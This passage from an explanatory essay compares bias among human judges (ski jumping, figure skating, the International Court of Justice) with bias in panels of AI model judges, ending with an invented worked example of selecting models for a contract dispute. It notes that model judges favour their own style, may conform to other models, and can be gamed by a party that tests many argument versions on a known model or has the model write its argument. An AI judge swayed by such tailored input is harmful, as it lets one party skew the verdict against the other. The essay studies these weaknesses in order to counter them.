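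When a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges gave very slightly lower marks, which cancelled the advantage. If the compatriot adds 0.4 points, the other four need to take off only 0.1 each. In figure skating, the other judges instead gave higher marks to a skater who had a compatriot on the panel, and most of the skater's advantage came from those marks. Skaters even benefited when compatriots judged other events. Zitzewitz interprets this as vote trading, in which a judge supports a colleague's skater in return for later support. The benefit across events is the strongest evidence for this, since a judge who isn't on the panel cannot affect its marks by arguing about the performance.

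The ski jumping and figure skating panels both contained judges from several countries, so diversity alone did not determine whether colleagues corrected a bias or joined in. Zitzewitz attributes part of the difference to who chose the judges. Ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased judges for events such as the Olympics, and judges showed less favouritism in minor competitions, apparently to protect their chances of selection. In figure skating, national federations picked the judges and chose the most biased ones.

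Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, studied ski jumping's main competitions from the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons and also found that judges gave compatriots significantly higher marks. Relying on the other judges to correct for this can disadvantage the athlete. If they each take off 0.1 because they expect favouritism, but the compatriot gives an honest mark, the athlete is worse off than with no compatriot on the panel.

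A rule change in another sport suggests that fear of exposure can restrain a judge even without discussion. In halfpipe freestyle skiing, competitors perform tricks in a channel of snow, and judges mark each run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's score was the average of five marks. The sport then moved to six or seven judges and began visibly striking out the highest and lowest marks on the published score sheet. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) compared 29,383 marks from before and after the change.

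| Competition | Compatriot's mark relative to the other judges', before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.43 | −0.10 |
| Women | +0.58 | +0.21 |

The fall appears in the marks as the judges gave them, so it is not just a result of removing the extreme marks. With controls for the run and the judge, favouritism was statistically significant before the change and mostly insignificant afterwards. The researchers suggest that judges did not want everyone to see their marks crossed out. An automatic alert for large gaps between marks arrived at about the same time and may have contributed, although the spread of marks for a given run did not narrow.

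A judge who cared only about helping a compatriot would still have had a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five judges give a run 80, 82, 84, 85 and 86, and a sixth, from the athlete's country, thinks it deserves 83. After the highest and lowest marks are dropped, the average is 83.5. If the sixth judge gives 95 instead, the 95 is dropped but the 86 now counts, and the average rises to 84.25. Dropping the extreme marks reduces the reward for exaggeration but doesn't remove it, so concern for reputation may have done much to restrain judges.

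After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, figure skating's governing body stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that judges could secretly break their deals. According to Zitzewitz, bias grew by about 20 per cent instead. His paper on the reform, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012), reports only a slight increase in a measure that combines favouritism and vote trading. The sport changed its scoring system and its panels at the same time, so the increase may not be due to secrecy alone. Still, defenders of secrecy in courts should consider that it hides judges' votes both from governments that might punish the judges and from anybody who might notice that they are partial.

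### Which of these effects model judges could have

Model judges can discuss a case if a program copies each model's verdict and reasons into the others' prompts and asks for a second vote. New arguments could work much as they do among people, and would help most when a minority has found a fault that the others can check. In the study of feedback on student programs, about three quarters of the invalid items drew an objection from at least one of the fourteen judges, but the majority rejected only 19 per cent. Discussion could at best have closed that gap of about 56 percentage points, and judges who also deferred to mistaken objections would have rejected more of the valid feedback.

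A lean towards or against a country is harder to correct through discussion, because there may be no single error to point out. If six of seven models lean against China, most of the arguments will lean that way too, and the seventh model will read six sets of reasons that oppose its own. A model can conform without any concern for its reputation. Irrelevant padding and false labels have changed model judges' verdicts, so being told that the other six models disagree might change them too. Post-training may add to the risk if it rewards a model for agreeing with people.

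AI judges are less likely to show the restraint that the halfpipe judges showed. Those judges could expect to meet the same colleagues again and hoped for further appointments. Neither incentive applies to a model that sees one case at a time, though training could have taught it to avoid looking biased. An operator could imitate ski jumping's federation by dropping biased models, but this would not change how a given model behaves.

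Vote trading requires repeated dealings, because a judge must remember a favour to return it. Models that keep no memory between cases cannot do this, and an operator who gave them one would risk vote trading for little obvious benefit. Two judges from the same model family may still both overrate that family's answers because they favour its style, which could look like vote trading to someone who saw only the scores.

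With models, an experimenter can separate the three mechanisms that Kastellec could not observe directly. Each judge first votes alone. One group of copies then learns only which other models are on the panel, a second sees the others' votes without their reasons, and a third sees the reasons without the votes. A fourth group votes again without new information, because models sometimes change their verdicts even then. Running the swap test on the votes before and after would show whether each kind of contact reduced or spread partiality. To test whether correct judges keep their verdicts when outnumbered, the experimenter can falsely tell them that all the others disagreed.

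A panel that discusses its cases should keep a record of how each model voted before the discussion, in ordinary use as well as in experiments. Without that record, a court or a losing party cannot tell whether seven models reached the same verdict independently or six of them followed the first.

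## Choosing the members of a panel: balance, exclusion and hidden identities

Discussion can correct a bias only if at least one panel member doesn't share it, and that depends on who chose the members. Courts and operators of model panels have three main remedies at this stage. *Balance* gives each side a judge who is likely to favour it. *Exclusion* removes judges who have a tie to a party. *Masking* hides the parties' identities, so a judge doesn't know whom a verdict would help.

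| Remedy | What it assumes | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Each side has one judge, and the two are equally partial | Yugoslavia's cases against ten NATO states, five of which had judges on the bench |
| Exclusion | Partiality comes with a tie that somebody can identify beforehand | Julia Sebutinde, who is not Israeli, if the reports of her sympathy for Israel are accurate |
| Masking | The rest of the file doesn't reveal the parties, and the law doesn't depend on who they are | Cambodia and Thailand's dispute over a well-known temple |

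Balance and exclusion often produce the same verdict. In the earlier example of two opposed national judges and thirteen colleagues who leaned mildly towards A, A would win about as often if both national judges were excluded. Exclusion works better when one national judge is more loyal than the other, but neither method corrects a lean shared by the remaining judges. The choice therefore depends largely on what a party's own judge contributes besides a vote.

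### Why the drafters chose balance

*The Role of the Judge ad hoc in Interstate Litigation* (De Brabandere, 2021) traces the ad hoc judge to arbitration between states in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In 1920, ten jurists met in The Hague to draft the statute of the International Court of Justice's predecessor, and Kirchmair has reconstructed their argument from the minutes. Bernard Loder, who became that court's first president, thought parties should choose judges only in arbitration. In a court, he would accept at most assessors, who could advise but not vote. Albert de Lapradelle predicted that a national judge would always publicly disapprove of a judgment against his country. He hoped judges would one day be "super-nationalised", but until then he wanted national judges to withdraw and assessors to replace them.

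Elihu Root objected that assessors would have a lower status than judges and so would satisfy neither the great powers nor the small ones. Lord Phillimore wanted each party to have a judge who would protect its interests and explain its legal system to the other judges. Mineichirō Adachi added that a national judge could help word judgments for people in the Far East, whose traditions differed from those of most of the bench. The committee settled the question in a closed meeting with no record, and its draft kept the national judge and added the ad hoc judge.

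Most of these reasons now look weak. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge in The Hague, pointed out that the court can ask the parties about their law during the proceedings. Thomas Buergenthal, another former judge, noted that national law seldom matters in the court's cases, and that states would be unlikely to appoint so many foreigners if they wanted someone to explain their law. He also thought that a party's lawyers were responsible for making sure the judges understood its arguments. Adachi's reason is even weaker for ad hoc judges, because they rarely if ever join the committees that draft the judgments.

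The remaining defence of ad hoc judges is trust, since a state may find it easier to accept defeat if a judge it chose took part in the deliberations. Brower and Lando (2020), in *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice*, argue that recent appointments have made ad hoc judges a way to improve states' perception of the court's impartiality. Brower was an ad hoc judge and Lando an officer of the court, so they knew the institution well but were not disinterested. States have chosen more foreigners as ad hoc judges, but this doesn't seem to have changed the votes, since those who sat between 2005 and 2016 were about as loyal to the states that chose them as earlier ones were. Trust doesn't always require such judges. Cambodia and Thailand did without them in the temple case, as did Belgium and the Netherlands in a frontier dispute.

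Balance is also harder to define when a dispute has more than two parties. In 1999, Yugoslavia brought ten separate cases over NATO's bombing. Five of the states it sued already had permanent judges on the court, and the court allowed the other five to appoint ad hoc judges in their own cases. Yugoslavia's ad hoc judge, Milenko Kreća, argued that Yugoslavia should have been allowed to choose five judges to match the five permanent ones. The Statute counts several parties "in the same interest" as one, but the court did not treat the NATO states that way.

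### Recusal

*Recusal* is a judge's withdrawal from a case. The court's Statute lets a member step aside for a "special reason" and lets the president tell a member to do so. If they disagree, the court decides. Kirchmair mentions only one occasion on which a president has used this power, in the South West Africa cases. Judge Zafrullah Khan did not sit because one of the parties had once nominated him as an ad hoc judge, although he had never acted as one. Nationality alone has apparently never led to a recusal.

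The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, by contrast, excludes judges from cases that individuals bring against the judges' own states. For decades, many of its judges chose not to hear such cases. In 2009 the court advised that they must not take part, and it included the exclusion in its rules from January 2010. Exclusion suits these cases because, as in Strasbourg, only one side is a state, so a national judge would have no counterpart.

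Kirchmair would like judges in The Hague to follow the Inter-American example. They could do so without amending the Statute. But a party with no national on the bench may be entitled to appoint an ad hoc judge, and Tom Dannenbaum, a legal scholar, thinks this applies even when the permanent judge has recused herself. If so, the state would merely replace a judge elected by the United Nations with one it had picked for the dispute. Kirchmair reads the rule more narrowly, but a state about to lose its judge would have a strong reason to adopt Dannenbaum's reading.

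Dannenbaum prefers a "cosmopolitan court", which would stop treating judges as nationals and would even allow several from one country. He hopes that judges would then stop seeing themselves as national judges. Puig and Strezhnev's experiment gives this idea some support, since merely telling arbitrators who had appointed them changed their decisions. But judges' attachment to their nationality is much older than an appointment made a few minutes earlier, and no court has tried Dannenbaum's proposal.

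Recusal also depends on how broadly a court defines a tie to a case. In the Marshall Islands' nuclear disarmament cases, excluding nationals of the parties would still have left judges from other nuclear-armed states on the bench. Excluding those judges too would have removed at least six members of the court. A definition that covered every shared interest would soon leave too few judges to hear a case.

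### Regional seats

Regional allocation balances the permanent bench before anyone knows who the parties will be. According to a commentary that Kirchmair cites, the Statute's words about "main forms of civilization" and principal legal systems were meant to reconcile the equality of states with the great powers' wish to always have a judge on the court.

The customary distribution prevents any one region from outvoting the rest, because the largest group has only five of the fifteen seats. This limits partiality if judges from the same region lean the same way. Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no sign that they do, and Dyevre found that judges divide over the West, which has allies in several regions. A bench could fill every regional quota and still have a majority that leans one way in a dispute between a Western state and one of its rivals. Regional seats may do more to broaden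 the range of legal traditions on the bench and make states willing to use the court than to make the bench impartial in a particular case.

### The same remedies for models

Excluding a judge is easier with models than in courts, because an operator can replace a model in minutes. Ansari and colleagues report that medical benchmarks use OpenAI's models as judges more than any others, and that the two OpenAI judges in their own test showed the strongest self-preference. The operator of a benchmark that tests an OpenAI model can avoid this problem by choosing other judges. Ansari and colleagues recommend using several model families and reporting each judge's results separately.

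The operator should exclude the families of both contestants, since removing only one leaves models from the other's family on the panel. On a public ranking where every major family competes, the panel then has to change from one comparison to the next, which makes the scores harder to compare. Awuni and colleagues found that removing one family from a balanced panel of four changed between 2.2 and 13.4 per cent of outcomes. Models from different families can also be linked, because a model trained on another developer's outputs may write like that developer's models.

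Choosing models from developers of different nationalities does not balance a panel if the models lean the same way, as most of Bladon and Bent's models did against China. An operator could instead measure how each model leans and pair one that favours one side with one that favours the other. But the two leans would cancel out only if they were equally strong in the case at hand, so it is safer, where possible, to choose models that hardly lean at all.

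Masking is as easy as exclusion but less reliable, because model judges favour their own style even when the names are hidden. An operator therefore has to disguise the text as well. *Beyond the Surface* reports that rewriting answers in another style reduced self-preference by 30 to 61 per cent in four models, but much of it remained.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found why disguising style may not be enough. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, then judged their own answers against other models'. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and more likely to choose the correct answer. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that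 both were in its own style, self-preference rose again. With no difference in style to go on, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. This is more a mistake about the question than partiality towards an author, so hiding authorship cannot remove it.

The facts of a dispute often identify the parties even when they are described neutrally, and sometimes this is unavoidable, as when an export rule applies only to Chinese companies. An operator can still hide which party proposed a model for the panel, as Puig and Strezhnev did with their blind appointments. Abboud and colleagues found that stating a user's nationality often changed a model's answers, though the average shift towards the user's country was small. There is therefore no reason to mention in a prompt where the operator is based or who is paying.

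### Who chooses the panel

All these remedies depend on someone applying them in good faith. After the test on Lemon's customer disputes, the Wolters Kluwer article from Kleros warned that a company has an incentive to name a favourable model, down to the version, in its contracts. The article proposes adapting the safeguards of human arbitration: lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, and a right to challenge them.

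An approved list protects the parties only if its keeper tests the models for bias as well as accuracy. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about choosing model judges in general, because a judge that agrees well with people overall may still be biased. The keeper has to test the models on the type of dispute in question and repeat the test whenever a developer updates a model.

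Disclosure should cover more than the model's version. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses model judges report how often the software failed to read a judge's reply and what it did when that happened, how many verdicts changed when the order was reversed, and how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. A losing party would also need the prompt, the language of the file and each model's vote.

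But telling the parties too early which models are on the panel creates a problem that human arbitration doesn't have. A party that knows the model can test a thousand versions of its argument on it and submit the one that wins most often. It could also have the same model write the argument. Mahbub and Feng found that their three larger models were more likely to choose a rival's correct answer when it came with an explanation the judging model had written. The parties could instead agree on a list of approved models, file their submissions and only then learn which ones are on the panel.

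Drawing the panel at random from the list would stop either party from choosing it. The Kleros paper compares this to ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case, and suggests that dozens of models could do the same at little cost. It also raises the question of whether large panels might cancel individual biases so well that nobody would need to challenge a model. But a larger panel would strengthen any bias that most of the models on the list share.

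Parties therefore still need to be able to challenge a model, but a challenge requires evidence. A company that handles thousands of disputes can afford to test a model, but a customer with a $60 claim cannot. Whoever keeps the list should publish the results of its swap tests and keep old versions available, so that a party can check the model that decided its case.

### A contract dispute between an American and a Chinese company

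The following example, whose numbers are invented, shows what these steps can achieve together. A Chinese manufacturer ships goods to an American retailer, which rejects them as late. The contract required delivery "within a reasonable time", and the manufacturer claims $4 million. Both companies have agreed to let five models decide the case on documents alone. Neither company has a tie to a model developer, so no model has to be excluded on that ground.

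The operator tests ten candidates on 200 old contract disputes, rewritten so that one side is American and the other Chinese. Each candidate decides every dispute four times, because the operator swaps the two sides' nationalities and, for each version, the order of their submissions. This produces 8,000 decisions.

| Candidate (invented figures) | Lean towards the American side, in points | Verdicts that change with the order |
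|---|---|---|
| American 1 | +11 | 9% |
| American 2 | +2 | 12% |
| American 3 | 0 | 56% |
| Chinese 1 | −9 | 11% |
| Chinese 2 | +7 | 8% |
| Chinese 3 | −2 | 13% |
| Chinese 4 | +1 | 10% |
| French | +1 | 14% |
| Korean | −2 | 12% |
| Canadian | −1 | 9% |

The operator drops American 1, Chinese 1 and Chinese 2, whose leans exceed 3 points. Nationality would have been a poor guide to which models to drop, since Chinese 2 favours the American side. The remaining differences are too small to matter. If chance alone changed a model's verdict in 15 per cent of the swapped pairs, its lean measured over 200 disputes would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

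American 3 has no measurable lean, but its verdicts seem to depend on the order of the submissions. Awuni and colleagues give a simple test for this. If a judge chooses one side with probability *p* each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50 per cent. A rate clearly above 50 per cent means the order is affecting the verdict, so the operator drops American 3 as well.

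Six candidates remain for five places. The operator gives them 500 questions about contract law with settled answers to see which ones make the same mistakes. The errors of American 2 and Chinese 4 have a correlation of 0.8, while the other pairs average 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of votes, a panel with both models would be worth about 2.1 votes, and a panel with only one of them about 2.3. The gain is small, but one candidate has to be dropped anyway. The operator keeps American 2 because the retailer might distrust a panel without an American model, just as states want a judge of their own in The Hague. The other members are Chinese 3 and the French, Korean and Canadian models.

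The operator then replaces the companies' names with "buyer" and "seller" and deletes their addresses. To check whether this hides the parties' nationalities, it asks separate copies of the models which party is Chinese, and they guess correctly nine times out of ten. The documents still show that the goods left from the port of Ningbo, and the seller's witness statements read like translations. Because the edits did not hide the nationalities, it was sensible to choose the members by how they voted with the nationalities visible.

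Each model now decides the real case twice, once with the seller's documents first and once with the buyer's. If its verdict changes, it abstains. The Canadian model abstains, and the other four find for the American retailer. The operator then recounts the votes, leaving out each model in turn, and the retailer wins every time by at least three votes to none. If the vote had been three to two, leaving out one model from the majority would have produced a tie, and the case would have gone to a human arbitrator who had not seen the votes.

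The verdict has passed every check but may still be unfair. Suppose all five models rate fluent testimony as more credible than clumsy testimony. The manufacturer's witnesses gave their statements in Chinese, and a poor translation made them sound evasive. The swap test missed this bias because it exchanged the nationalities without changing the prose, and every document in the test disputes was in fluent English. The legal questions could not reveal it because they involved no witnesses. Masking the names and changing which side's documents came first both left the poor translation in place. Removing any one model leaves four with the same bias.

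Comparing the panel's verdicts with those of human arbitrators can reveal the problem. The operator gives 100 finished disputes with translated evidence to experienced arbitrators from both countries, who read the original statements and don't see the panel's verdicts. They find for the party with the translated witnesses in 50 disputes, while the panel does so in 32. The arbitrators may be biased too, but a gap of 18 cases gives the operator a reason to read the files and look for a cause. If someone suspects the translations, a new swap test, with the same statements rewritten in fluent English, can confirm that they are the cause. The operator can then pay for a better translation and have the manufacturer's case decided again.
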